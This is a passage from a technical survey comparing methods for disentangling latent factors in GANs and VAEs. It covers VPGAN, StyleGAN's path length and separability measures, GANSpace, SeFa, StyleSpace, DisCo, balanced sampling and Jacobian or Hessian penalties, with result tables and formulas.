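Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, used nearly the reverse of the contrastive game. In their VPGAN, a network is given two images generated from latent codes that differ in only one variable, and it has to predict which variable changed. After the GAN is trained, a new network learns the same task from a small number of image pairs, and its accuracy on other pairs is the VP score. The score needs neither labels nor an encoder, so it works for GANs trained on photographs.

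The VP score correlated with the FactorVAE score across VAEs, at 0.82 on Shapes3D but only 0.56 on dSprites. The VP score fails when a model leaves out some factors and separates the rest. For instance, some β-VAEs with a large β dropped shape and rotation but still got high VP scores.

Zhu and colleagues measured disentanglement and realism on the same CelebA images. In the table, α is the weight of the guessing game.

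| Model | VP score (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | 12.9 | 20.4 |
| InfoGAN, λ = 0.001 | 34.5 | 24.1 |
| VPGAN, α = 0.001 | 58.4 | 22.3 |
| VPGAN, α = 0.01 | 62.1 | 27.8 |
| VPGAN, α = 0.1 | 64.5 | 32.8 |
| FactorVAE | 75.0 | 73.9 |

With the smallest α, VPGAN scored 45.5 points higher than a plain GAN, and its FID rose by only 1.9. Raising α a hundredfold added 6.1 more points but also raised FID by another 10.5. As with the contrastive regularizer, the trade-off became steep only when the extra term was strong. A second version, which feeds latent variables into different layers of the generator, scored 70.3 with an FID of 56.9.

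The comparison favours VPGAN, however, because VPGAN is trained on almost the same task that the score measures. A high VP score means that each latent variable has a recognisable effect, but that effect may involve more than one factor of variation. FactorVAE scored highest without training on this task, although its faces were blurred. On 3D Chairs, VPGAN's lead over InfoGAN was much smaller, 42.0 to 36.7, and its FID was slightly worse.

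Zhu and colleagues also added their guessing game to CascadeVAE, a VAE method that encourages independent latent variables. The mean FactorVAE score over ten seeds rose from 91.3% to 91.7% on dSprites and from 94.7% to 95.6% on Shapes3D, well within the spread between runs. This agrees with the two runs in which Lin and colleagues saw no effect of their contrastive term on FactorVAE. Such games seem to give GANs something that good VAEs already have.

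### What small synthetic benchmarks can test

The dSprites experiments are enough to refute the claim that GANs are inherently bad at disentanglement. By 2021, different groups had produced several counterexamples using different objectives. The retrained InfoGAN is the most informative, because it closed the gap in FactorVAE score without any new reward for separate factors.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about realism. A dSprites image is a white shape on a black background, so a generator can match the data without drawing texture, hair or shadows. The factors are also independent by design, so experiments on dSprites cannot show a conflict that arises from correlated factors.

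Success on one synthetic dataset is also weak evidence that a method will succeed on another. Locatello and colleagues found that good settings carried over between dSprites and Color-dSprites but not between the other datasets they compared. IB-GAN's good results on those two datasets are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two. The researchers also tuned most of these methods using the true factors, which are unknown for ordinary photographs.

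For photographs of faces, the evidence from these GANs is mostly visual. InfoGAN-CR produced plausible latent traversals on CelebA, but the images were only 32×32 pixels and came from a single run. OOGAN worked at 256×256, where VAEs produced poor images, but its results there lacked a standard disentanglement score. To test whether disentangled factors and realistic detail can coexist, researchers needed high-resolution images with known factors and generators large enough to produce them.

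## Studies of finished GANs: factors found after training

A GAN trained only for realism may still separate the factors of variation, but along directions in its latent space that don't match single latent variables. From 2018 on, researchers looked for such directions in finished generators, mostly versions of StyleGAN trained on photographs. The search doesn't change the generator's weights, so it doesn't make the images less realistic. If a network with an excellent FID has a separate direction for each factor, realism and separate factors can coexist, at least in that network.

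### Perceptual path length and linear separability

Karras and colleagues wanted measures that need neither an encoder nor known factors, and they introduced two. Perceptual path length measures how evenly an image changes on the way from one latent code to another. The program draws two codes $z_1$ and $z_2$ from the prior, maps them to W space, picks a random point $t$ on the straight line between them, and compares the image at that point with the image a tiny step further on:

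$$l_W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\Big(g\big(\mathrm{lerp}(f(z_1), f(z_2); t)\big),\; g\big(\mathrm{lerp}(f(z_1), f(z_2); t+\epsilon)\big)\Big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the mapping network, $g$ is the rest of the generator, lerp is the point on the line, and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. The perceptual distance $d$ grows with the square of a small change, so the formula divides by $\epsilon^2$. In Z, the space of the prior, the path follows an arc instead of a line.

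Because the measure squares the rate of change, sudden changes make the path longer. If an image changes by a total of $D$ at a constant rate, the average squared rate is $D^2$. If the whole change happens within a tenth of the path, the rate there is $10D$, and the average over the full path is $0.1 \times 100D^2 = 10D^2$.

Linear separability measures whether a flat boundary in latent space divides images with an attribute from images without it. For each of 40 facial attributes, such as gender, Karras and colleagues generated 200,000 images, labelled them with a classifier and kept the more confident half. They then fitted a linear boundary to the latent codes and computed $H(Y|X)$, the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains when we know the side $X$ of the boundary. The score is

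$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i|X_i)\Big)$$

A perfect set of boundaries scores 1. The results below are for FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs at 1024×1024 pixels. Lower is better in every column.

| Generator | Space | FID | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 5.25 | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | Z | 4.87 | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | W | 4.87 | 324.5 | 6.52 |
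| StyleGAN, without mapping network | Z | 5.06 | 283.5 | 9.88 |
| StyleGAN | W | 4.40 | 234.0 | 3.79 |

If errors were equally common for all attributes, separability scores of 3.79, 10.78 and 170.29 would correspond to error rates of about 0.5%, 1.1% and 2.8% per attribute. Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator improved FID. It also made Z much more entangled, while W was less entangled than Z had been before the change. How entangled a GAN looks therefore depends on which of its spaces we inspect.

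The short paths in W are due partly to StyleGAN's noise inputs, not just to the mapping network. Before Karras and colleagues added noise to the generator's layers, the path length in W was 446.2, longer than the traditional generator's in Z. Adding noise cut it to 200.5 but hardly changed separability, which went from 3.61 to 3.54.

Neither measure depends on the latent axes. Rotating W leaves path length unchanged, and it leaves separability unchanged because a boundary can have any orientation. The scores are evidence that many attributes have a consistent direction in W, but they don't show how to find that direction without labels.

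### Finding directions without labels

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, looked for the directions in which W codes vary most. They sampled many codes from the prior, passed them through the mapping network and applied PCA to the results. A user can then move a W code along any principal component and see how the image changes.

In a StyleGAN2 trained on cats, GANSpace held the first eight principal components fixed and randomised the other 504. The cat and its background changed, but the pose and camera angle stayed roughly the same. When eight random directions were held fixed instead, almost everything changed. In all the models GANSpace examined, large changes in geometry and viewpoint came only from about the first 20 components.

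A component with high variance can still control more than one factor. In the face model, the second component changed both head rotation and gender. StyleGAN feeds the W code to every layer, so Härkönen and colleagues could apply this component to only the first three layers, where it mostly rotated the head.

Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, also found that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled, and that replacing PCA with independent component analysis (ICA) improved them. ICA may have helped because of how codes are distributed in W. It looks for independent axes, which it cannot identify if the codes are Gaussian, but Härkönen and colleagues had found that the principal coordinates of W are nearly independent and not Gaussian.

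Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, did without sampling. Their method, SeFa (also called ClosedForm), uses only the weights of the layer that receives the latent code. This layer computes $Az + b$, so moving the code by a distance $\alpha$ along a direction $n$ adds $\alpha A n$ to the output, whatever the starting code. SeFa looks for the directions of length 1 that change the output most:

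$$n^* = \arg\max_{\lVert n \rVert = 1} \lVert A n \rVert^2$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$ with the largest eigenvalues. For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 9 and 1. Raising both latent variables together changes the output three times as much as raising one and lowering the other, so SeFa ranks the joint direction first. For StyleGAN, $A$ is the stack of matrices that turn a W code into settings for the layers. The calculation takes less than a second.

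SeFa can miss a factor that changes little at this stage. Shen and Zhou could not find a direction for eyeglasses in Progressive GAN, StyleGAN's predecessor. The best candidate was the direction they had already found for gender, which changed the gender score by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the eyeglasses score by only 0.09.

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, learned the directions instead, using a prediction task much like VPGAN's but with the generator fixed. Their method moves a random code along one of $K$ candidate directions and generates images from the old and new codes. A second network predicts the direction and size of the move from the two images. Training adjusts both the directions and this network, which favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart.

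Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision evaluated the traversals. A direction counted as interpretable if it worked consistently across images and changed a single, easily understood factor. The table gives the share of positive ratings.

| Directions | MNIST | Anime faces | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Latent axes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
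| Learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The learned directions were far better than random ones on three datasets, but hardly better on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. The ImageNet column is for BigGAN, a large GAN that generates images of a requested class. Its latent axes scored almost as well as the learned directions, although its training has no reward for readable codes, unlike InfoGAN's. Rotating the prior does not change the adversarial loss, so the special role of BigGAN's axes must come from something else, perhaps the architecture. The learned directions were still useful, since one of them removed the background.

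### Labels and correlated training data

With labels, a researcher can look for a direction for a named attribute. InterFaceGAN, a method from 2020, generates many images, labels them with a classifier, and fits a linear boundary between the latent codes with and without the attribute. To edit an image, it moves the image's latent code at right angles to the boundary. InterFaceGAN found a direction for eyeglasses in Progressive GAN, but in Shen and Zhou's test, moving along that direction changed the gender score by 0.37 and the eyeglasses score by only 0.24.

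In *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls* (2021), Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues traced such side effects to the training photographs. In CelebA-HQ, people with glasses are mostly older men, while those without are mostly young women. A GAN trained on CelebA-HQ reproduces this pattern, and so do the examples InterFaceGAN uses to learn its boundary.

Suppose a latent space has one axis for glasses and one for age, with each factor at +1 or −1. Old people (+1) make up 80% of those with glasses and 20% of those without. The average code is then (1, 0.6) with glasses and (−1, −0.6) without. Adding the difference, (2, 1.2), to a code changes age as well as glasses, even though the space is perfectly disentangled. If we select equal numbers of old and young people within each group, the averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and adding their difference changes only glasses.

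Doubinsky and colleagues did this for glasses, gender, smile and age together. They drew 1,000 codes from up to a million generated images, with all 16 combinations about equally common, then took the difference between the averages. The table lists the absolute change in each score after an edit for glasses. "Corrected" is InterFaceGAN with its own remedy, which makes the direction perpendicular to those of the other attributes.

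| Generator and space | Method | Glasses | Gender | Smile | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, Z | InterFaceGAN | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Progressive GAN, Z | InterFaceGAN, corrected | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Progressive GAN, Z | Balanced sampling | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| StyleGAN, Z | InterFaceGAN | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Balanced sampling | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
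| StyleGAN, W | InterFaceGAN | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| StyleGAN, W | Balanced sampling | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Balancing did not change the generators, so most of the side effects in Z came from the search for a direction, and a cleaner direction already existed. In W, InterFaceGAN's edits were fairly clean before balancing, which improved them little.

Some entanglement remained. In Progressive GAN, the balanced edit for age still changed the gender score by 0.13, nearly as much as it changed the age score (0.14). Doubinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers used to compute these scores may share the bias of their training photographs.

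Härkönen and colleagues, who used no labels, found the same kind of side effects. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, while family cars appeared in woods or city streets, as in advertisements. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth. Some combinations could not be produced. The edit for wrinkles aged adults but hardly changed a child's face, and the edit for lipstick had little or no effect on men. Correlated factors therefore limit an edit's effect even when a direction for it exists.

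### Single channels in StyleSpace

The methods so far look for directions because W has no preferred axes. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) examined the next stage of StyleGAN2, the numbers that each layer computes from the W code. Each of these numbers, called a style channel, scales one feature map, a grid of values that marks where a visual feature appears. A generator for 1024×1024 images has 9,088 style channels, of which 6,048 control feature maps and 3,040 control the conversion to colour. Together, all the channels form a space called S, or StyleSpace.

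The axes of S, unlike those of W, are not arbitrary. Each style channel acts on its feature map without a learned matrix in between, and the network applies a nonlinear function to each map separately, so it cannot undo a rotation of S.

Wu and colleagues measured DCI disentanglement for faces by generating 500,000 images and labelling them with classifiers for CelebA attributes. They kept 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common, and for each one used only the highest-scoring 2% and lowest-scoring 2% of images.

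| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

W and S score nearly the same on informativeness, so the advantage of S comes from how it arranges the information. *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022) reports the same advantage for S in StyleGAN3. The scores cannot be compared with those on drawn shapes, because the labels come from classifiers and leave out all borderline faces.

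Wu and colleagues also searched for channels that act on one part of the picture. For 1,000 generated faces, they computed which pixels each channel affects most and compared them with a map of hair, mouth, clothes and other regions. Of the 6,048 feature-map channels, 1,871 (31%) consistently affected one region. Four of these affected the ear, controlling its visibility, its shape and an earring. The share of such channels was lower for cars (15%) and bedrooms (8%).

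To find the channel for a named attribute, Wu and colleagues compared the average style code of example images with the average over all generated images. As few as 10 to 30 examples were often enough. Of 26 attributes, 16 had at least one channel of their own. Gender, black hair and grey hair had exactly one each. The other ten, such as "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", had none. Wu and colleagues consider these attributes entangled by nature, and it is hard to make a face look younger without changing its skin, hair and shape.

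StyleSpace Analysis found that editing a single channel changed other attributes less than GANSpace and InterFaceGAN edits that changed the target attribute by the same amount. This held for gender, grey hair and lipstick at every edit strength. These results are the best evidence that a GAN trained on photographs can have latent variables that each control one factor, although these variables are computed inside the generator, not sampled from the prior.

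### Scores on datasets with known factors

Photographs lack true factor values, so these studies could not compare GANs with VAEs on the standard tests. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, made the comparison possible with a three-step method:

1. Train StyleGAN2 on a benchmark dataset, without any reward for disentanglement.
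2. Find ten perpendicular directions in W with an unsupervised method, and arrange them as the columns of a matrix $N$. The ten numbers $wN$ are the new representation of an image with W code $w$.
3. Generate 500,000 images and train an encoder to predict $wN$ from the image. The encoder can then read real images, so the usual scores apply.

They tested GANSpace, SeFa, Voynov and Babenko's method, and a new method, DeepSpectral. DeepSpectral extends SeFa to deeper layers by computing the Jacobian of a layer's output at one fixed code and taking the directions that change this output most. For each of three datasets, they trained eight GANs with different random seeds and ran every method on each GAN with five seeds. For Isaac3D, a set of 737,280 images with nine factors, they trained only one GAN. The table gives the mean MIG.

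| Directions from | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.190 |
| SeFa | 0.137 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.448 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.098 | 0.398 | 0.155 | 0.352 |
| Voynov and Babenko | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.073 | 0.140 |

Khrulkov and colleagues compared these results with those of the thousands of VAEs that Locatello and colleagues trained. On average, the GANs matched or beat most of the VAE methods, and for many combinations of method and dataset the GANs' scores varied less between runs. On Cars3D, GANSpace had a higher average score than any VAE method. For the other datasets, the team had to reconstruct the VAE scores from published plots, so small differences there mean little.

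The VAE scores also cover a wide range of regularization strengths, including poor ones, while the GAN methods had little or nothing to tune. This is a fair comparison for a user without labels, who cannot tell good settings from bad. It is less informative about the best each kind of model can do. The scores are not high in absolute terms either, since a perfect MIG is 1.

The representations were about as useful as those of VAEs in two further tests. In the first, a network had to complete visual puzzles from the ten numbers, and with SeFa's directions it usually solved over 95% of them. The second measured how much predictions changed with a factor that should not affect them. On this test, VAEs did slightly better on Shapes3D and slightly worse on Cars3D.

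On Isaac3D, SeFa also scored higher (0.448) than two versions of InfoStyleGAN (0.328 and 0.404), a StyleGAN trained with InfoGAN's reward. Khrulkov and colleagues concluded that such rewards may not be necessary. All of SeFa's runs used the same GAN, so its small standard deviation of 0.005 reflects only variation from training the encoder, and another GAN might have scored quite differently.

The GANs in this study were trained with more than the adversarial loss. The listed settings include StyleGAN2's penalty on uneven path lengths. For 90% of the images, the generator also combined two latent codes, a technique that Karras and colleagues introduced to make the layers' effects more independent. The penalty treats all directions in W alike, so it cannot align the axes with the factors, but it can make the space more regular and the factors easier to find.

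Khrulkov and colleagues also tested Progressive GAN, which has no W space, on Shapes3D. The best method, DeepSpectral, reached a MIG of 0.138, compared with 0.398 for StyleGAN2. They attributed the lower scores to less realistic images, since the encoder is trained on generated images and then applied to real ones. If they are right, realism helps disentanglement in this method. But the difference in architecture between the two GANs could explain the gap just as well.

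### DisCo: learning directions and encoder together

Ren, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, combined the search for directions and the training of the encoder in one method, DisCo. The generator $G$ again stays fixed. For a code $z$, a direction $a_d$ and a step size $\epsilon$, the encoder $E$ reads the images before and after the step, and DisCo records the change in each of its 32 outputs:

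$$v = \big|\,E\big(G(z + \epsilon\, a_d)\big) - E\big(G(z)\big)\,\big|$$

DisCo trains the encoder and 64 candidate directions so that changes from the same direction resemble each other and changes from different directions do not. An additional loss encourages each direction to affect only one of the encoder's outputs. Several candidates may control the same factor, so if changes from two directions are almost identical, DisCo stops pushing them apart and treats them as a match.

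The table gives means over 25 runs. Its last row shows DisCo on an ordinary VAE instead of a GAN. Ren and colleagues chose the settings of FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and InfoGAN-CR by grid search.

| Method | Cars3D MIG | Cars3D DCI | Shapes3D MIG | Shapes3D DCI | MPI3D MIG | MPI3D DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.142 | 0.161 | 0.434 | 0.611 | 0.099 | 0.240 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.406 | 0.613 | 0.114 | 0.237 |
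| InfoGAN-CR | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.297 | 0.478 | 0.163 | 0.241 |
| SeFa on StyleGAN2 | 0.083 | 0.243 | 0.307 | 0.525 | 0.183 | 0.318 |
| DisCo on StyleGAN2 | 0.179 | 0.271 | 0.512 | 0.708 | 0.222 | 0.292 |
| DisCo on a VAE | 0.103 | 0.211 | 0.331 | 0.844 | 0.068 | 0.288 |

On StyleGAN2, DisCo beat the tuned VAEs on both scores on all three datasets. The earlier search methods had not done this. On Shapes3D, for example, FactorVAE had a higher MIG than any of them.

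DisCo loses its lead on the FactorVAE score. On Shapes3D, DisCo scored 0.88, β-TCVAE 0.87 and SeFa 0.95. On MPI3D, DisCo scored 0.37 and SeFa 0.52. Ren and colleagues noted the disagreement between the scores and pointed to latent traversals in which DisCo looked better. DisCo's additional loss may also explain the disagreement, because it encourages a single output per factor, which is what MIG rewards. In a test with one seed on Shapes3D, removing this loss lowered MIG from 0.547 to 0.134, but lowered DCI disentanglement only from 0.730 to 0.681.

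DisCo's separation of factors depends on the encoder that reads the images as well as on the generator. In theory, an encoder could learn to tell apart any set of different directions, even if one changes floor colour and another changes floor and wall colour together. Ren and colleagues argued that their small encoder can't do this. When they replaced it with a network about six times as large, MIG fell from 0.562 to 0.03. The larger network also ended with a higher training loss, 0.725 instead of 0.550, so MIG may have fallen because the network trained badly.

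For faces, Ren and colleagues used a score that combines an edit's accuracy with its lack of side effects. On a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, their method, DisCo, averaged 0.591 over four attributes, compared with 0.549 for the best earlier method, Voynov and Babenko's. DisCo scored clearly higher on smiles but lower on age (0.516 compared with 0.627).

### Editing real photographs

All these edits start from a latent code. A generated image comes with one, but for a real photograph we first have to find a code that reproduces it, which is called GAN inversion. One approach adjusts a code by gradient descent until the generated image matches the photograph, and another trains an encoder to predict the code. The uncertainty principles for GANs with encoders give one reason an exact inverse may not exist.

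Wu and colleagues ran the gradient method in three spaces. A code in W has 512 numbers, which all the layers share. W+ gives each of the 18 layers its own W code, for a total of 9,216 numbers. A code in S has 9,088 numbers. Reconstructions looked most faithful in S, less so in W+ and least in W. When they edited the codes, the results looked most natural in W, less so in W+ and least in S.

The conflict arises because the generator computes all 9,088 style channels from the same 512 numbers, so during normal generation the style codes occupy only a small part of S. The gradient method can pick a code outside that part to match details such as a stray hair or an unusual background. This code reproduces the photograph, but the generator never learned to make realistic images from nearby codes, so a small edit may produce artefacts.

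As a compromise, Wu and colleagues trained an encoder to predict S codes from real photographs, then refined each code with only 50 gradient steps instead of a few thousand. The encoder keeps the code near the region the generator normally uses, and the gradient steps remove small errors. The edited photographs had no visible artefacts, though the encoder worked on images reduced to 128×128 pixels.

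This trade-off is between matching a particular photograph and being able to edit it, so it is not evidence that realistic generators must be entangled. The same single-channel edits worked well on generated faces. The trade-off does show that a generator with a good FID, which compares whole distributions, may still be unable to reproduce some real images from an ordinary code.

### Mutual information and FID across 800 models

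Evidence from a few famous networks does not settle whether realism and readable codes usually go together. *GILBO* (Alemi and Fischer, 2018) examined 700 GANs and 100 VAEs on each of four datasets. The GANs used seven versions of the adversarial loss and a wide range of settings. For every finished model, Alemi and Fischer trained a new encoder to recover the latent code from generated images, then computed a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the images. InfoGAN trains its generator to increase the same kind of bound, but the GANs in this study were not trained to do so.

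For some settings, every version of the adversarial loss produced models whose images contained almost no information about the code. None of the VAEs failed this way. On MNIST, the GANs with the best FID clustered near 11 nats of this information, and FID got worse on either side of that value. A model that had only memorised 50,000 training images would have $\log 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats, so Alemi and Fischer suspected memorisation.

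FID and information were less closely related on photographs. Three GANs trained on CelebA all had an FID of 49, but their bounds on information were 41, 70 and 104 nats. To interpret these bounds, Alemi and Fischer encoded a generated face, sampled 15 codes that were plausible under the encoder, and generated new faces from them. The new faces shared only broad attributes with the original at 41 nats, but were almost identical to it at 104 nats.

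The encoder's failures could have exaggerated the differences. A slower method that searched for each image's code separately gave 87, 111 and 155 nats, the same order with smaller ratios. FID therefore does not determine how much of the code an observer can read from the image, at least among GANs of this quality, though an FID of 49 is poor by StyleGAN's standards. As with InfoGAN's reward, a high value in nats doesn't mean that the codes are disentangled.

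### Choosing directions after the fact

A latent space with hundreds of dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and published figures show the ones that worked. Voynov and Babenko learned 200 directions on CelebA-HQ, and 30% of the ratings were positive, which corresponds to about 60 interpretable directions. By the same standard, 200 random directions would contain about 58. Ten convincing face edits are therefore weak evidence that a method works or that the latent space is well organized, unless the researchers also report how many candidates they discarded.

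People also decide what a direction means. In GANSpace, a user tries components and ranges of layers, and names the useful combinations. Wu and colleagues ranked channels automatically but examined the top 30 for each attribute by hand, and described their count of meaningful channels as subjective. Someone who expects to find hair colour, pose and glasses will recognise them more easily than an unfamiliar factor.

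The three-step method of Khrulkov and colleagues avoids most of this because it fixes ten directions before anyone looks at the factors. Labels can still influence the choice of settings. In DisCo, two directions count as duplicates when their similarity exceeds a threshold. Lowering that threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 reduced MIG on Shapes3D from 0.547 to 0.244, and computing MIG requires the true factors.

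A generator may have a direction for an attribute even when a search fails to find it. SeFa found no direction for eyeglasses in Progressive GAN, but InterFaceGAN found one, and balanced sampling found a cleaner one. A clean edit shows that a direction exists, but when an edit is entangled, the cause may be the generator, the data or the search.

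## Experiments on large GANs: architecture, geometric penalties and a few labels

Between 2018 and 2023, several groups changed one component of a high-quality GAN and measured both disentanglement and image quality in the same model. If disentanglement and realism conflict, a change that improves disentanglement should usually worsen FID.

### StyleGAN with InfoGAN's reward

Nie and colleagues built Info-StyleGAN by adding InfoGAN's reward to StyleGAN. Its mapping network receives a factor code $c$, with one entry per factor, next to the usual random input $z$. As in InfoGAN, an encoder $E$ estimates $c$ from the image. Training adds the error of this estimate to the losses of the generator and the encoder:

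$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert E(G(c, z)) - c \rVert$$

The main test used Isaac3D, a dataset of realistically textured images of a robot arm holding an object in a kitchen. Nie and colleagues reduced the images to 128×128 pixels because VAEs have trouble with higher resolutions. The table gives means and standard deviations over four runs.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | FID | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
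| β-VAE | 1.9 | 122.6 ± 2.0 | 0.231 ± 0.068 |
| FactorVAE | 6.9 | 305.8 ± 142.1 | 0.245 ± 0.034 |
| β-TCVAE | 1.9 | 155.4 ± 13.6 | 0.216 ± 0.074 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 3.3 | 80.7 ± 30.8 | 0.342 ± 0.139 |
| Info-StyleGAN, small | 3.4 | 8.10 ± 2.25 | 0.404 ± 0.085 |
| Info-StyleGAN | 49.1 | 2.19 ± 0.48 | 0.328 ± 0.057 |

The differences in FID are far larger than the spread between runs. Network size does not fully explain them, since the small Info-StyleGAN has about as many parameters as InfoGAN-CR and half as many as FactorVAE. Nie and colleagues also enlarged the VAEs to the size of the full Info-StyleGAN. The larger VAEs produced better images, but the images were still blurry and missed some of the variation in the dataset.

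The differences in MIG are harder to interpret with only four runs per model. The small Info-StyleGAN leads FactorVAE by 0.159, about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference. The full version leads by 0.083, or 2.5 standard errors, which is borderline for so few runs. InfoGAN-CR varied so much that its score can't be distinguished from either version's. The small version leads the full one by only 1.5 standard errors, too little to conclude that the larger network, which has the better FID, disentangles worse. Even so, the results show that a GAN can make far more realistic images than these VAEs while disentangling at least as well.

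Nie and colleagues concluded that StyleGAN's structure favours disentanglement more strongly than the added penalties in VAEs or InfoGAN-CR. The scores don't support this for InfoGAN-CR, which also did about as well as Info-StyleGAN on dSprites, with a FactorVAE score of 0.85 against 0.84 and a MIG of 0.27 against 0.29. Info-StyleGAN's lead over VAEs on dSprites may depend on tuning, because FactorVAE had a MIG of 0.18 in this comparison, while Lin and colleagues list 0.43 for a FactorVAE with a strong penalty.

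Part of the benefit may come from progressive growing, a training schedule that starts with tiny images and adds layers for higher resolutions. With this schedule, MIG tended to be higher and depended less on the choice of γ.

Architecture can also give individual latent variables a special role. BigGAN feeds some of its latent variables directly into deeper layers. Peebles and colleagues (2020) found in *The Hessian Penalty* that some of these variables control lighting, colour filtering or the removal of the background. Rotating the latent code would mix variables that enter at different layers, so the network does not treat all rotations alike. This may be why people rated BigGAN's latent axes almost as highly as the directions that Voynov and Babenko learned.

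### Smoother generators

Several other experiments kept the architecture and added a penalty on the generator's Jacobian $J$. Most of these penalties concern the matrix $J^\top J$, which contains the squared lengths of the Jacobian's columns and the dot products between different columns. The condition number of this matrix is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. When it is large, a small step in one latent direction changes the image far more than an equal step in another.

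In *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018) trained ten GANs on MNIST that differed only in their random seed. In about half of them the condition number rose early and stayed high, and in the others it fell again. The four runs with the lowest condition numbers also had the four best image scores. Runs with high condition numbers often failed to produce some digits.

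To test whether the condition number was a cause, Odena and colleagues intervened on it. Their method, Jacobian clamping, moves a latent code by a small random step and compares the two images:

$$Q = \frac{\lVert G(z) - G(z') \rVert}{\lVert z - z' \rVert}$$

The method penalizes the generator when $Q$ rises above 20 or falls below 1. With this penalty, nine of ten runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ended with good scores, as did all ten on STL-10, a similar dataset. In the one failed run, the method had not kept $Q$ within these limits. The penalty improved the average FID, but the best runs with it were no better than the best runs without it.

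Odena and colleagues also showed that a well-conditioned generator can produce poor images. They trained a generator without a discriminator to memorise 5,000 different digits and 5,000 copies of a single "4". Its condition number was lower than in the good GAN runs, but it mostly produced blurred fours and nines when given new codes. Good conditioning still seems to make adversarial training more reliable.

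These results bear on whether adversarial training distorts the latent space. Odena and colleagues cite two 2017 comparisons, by Grover and colleagues and by Danihelka and colleagues, in which invertible networks were less evenly sensitive to their inputs after adversarial training than after maximum-likelihood training. But many of Odena and colleagues' own GANs stayed well conditioned, so adversarial training does not always cause this distortion.

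StyleGAN2 uses a stricter penalty, path length regularization. Karras and colleagues draw an image $y$ of random noise and penalise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\lVert J^\top y \rVert - a\Big)^2$$

where $a$ is a running average of the lengths $\lVert J^\top y \rVert$. The penalty is smallest when the columns of $J$ are perpendicular and equally long at every point in W space. They could not simply minimise perceptual path length, the measure of how much images change between nearby codes, because a generator that always made the same image would have a path length of zero.

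Path length regularization raised FID on cars and lowered recall, the share of real images that the generator can produce, from 0.493 to 0.452. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose slightly. The worse FID therefore probably reflects lost variety more than worse individual images.

Neither path length regularization nor Jacobian clamping can align the latent axes with the factors, because both treat all directions in the latent space alike.

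### The Hessian Penalty and orthogonal Jacobians

The Hessian Penalty of Peebles and colleagues does depend on the axes. It discourages interactions, in which the value of one latent variable alters the effect of another. For a single output of the network, such as a pixel, the penalty is

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \left( \frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial z_i\, \partial z_j} \right)^2$$

When the generator has many outputs, the method uses the largest of their penalties. Suppose a pixel's brightness is $z_1^2 + z_2$. The two variables act separately, so the penalty is zero. After a 45-degree rotation, the first term becomes $(z_1 - z_2)^2/2$, which contains the product $-z_1 z_2$, so the penalty is positive. If the brightness were $3z_1 + z_2$, no rotation would create a product, and the penalty would be zero for both the original and the rotated generator. Peebles and colleagues therefore describe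 their method as a weak prior.

Computing all these derivatives for a large network would be slow. Peebles and colleagues instead draw random vectors $v$ whose entries are +1 or −1, and use the identity

$$\mathrm{Var}_v\big(v^\top H v\big) = 2 \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} H_{ij}^2$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. They estimate $v^\top H v$ from three nearby images, as $[G(z + \epsilon v) - 2G(z) + G(z - \epsilon v)]/\epsilon^2$. Two random vectors per step are usually enough.

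Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, penalised overlap between the Jacobian's columns instead:

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \big( J_i^\top J_j \big)^2$$

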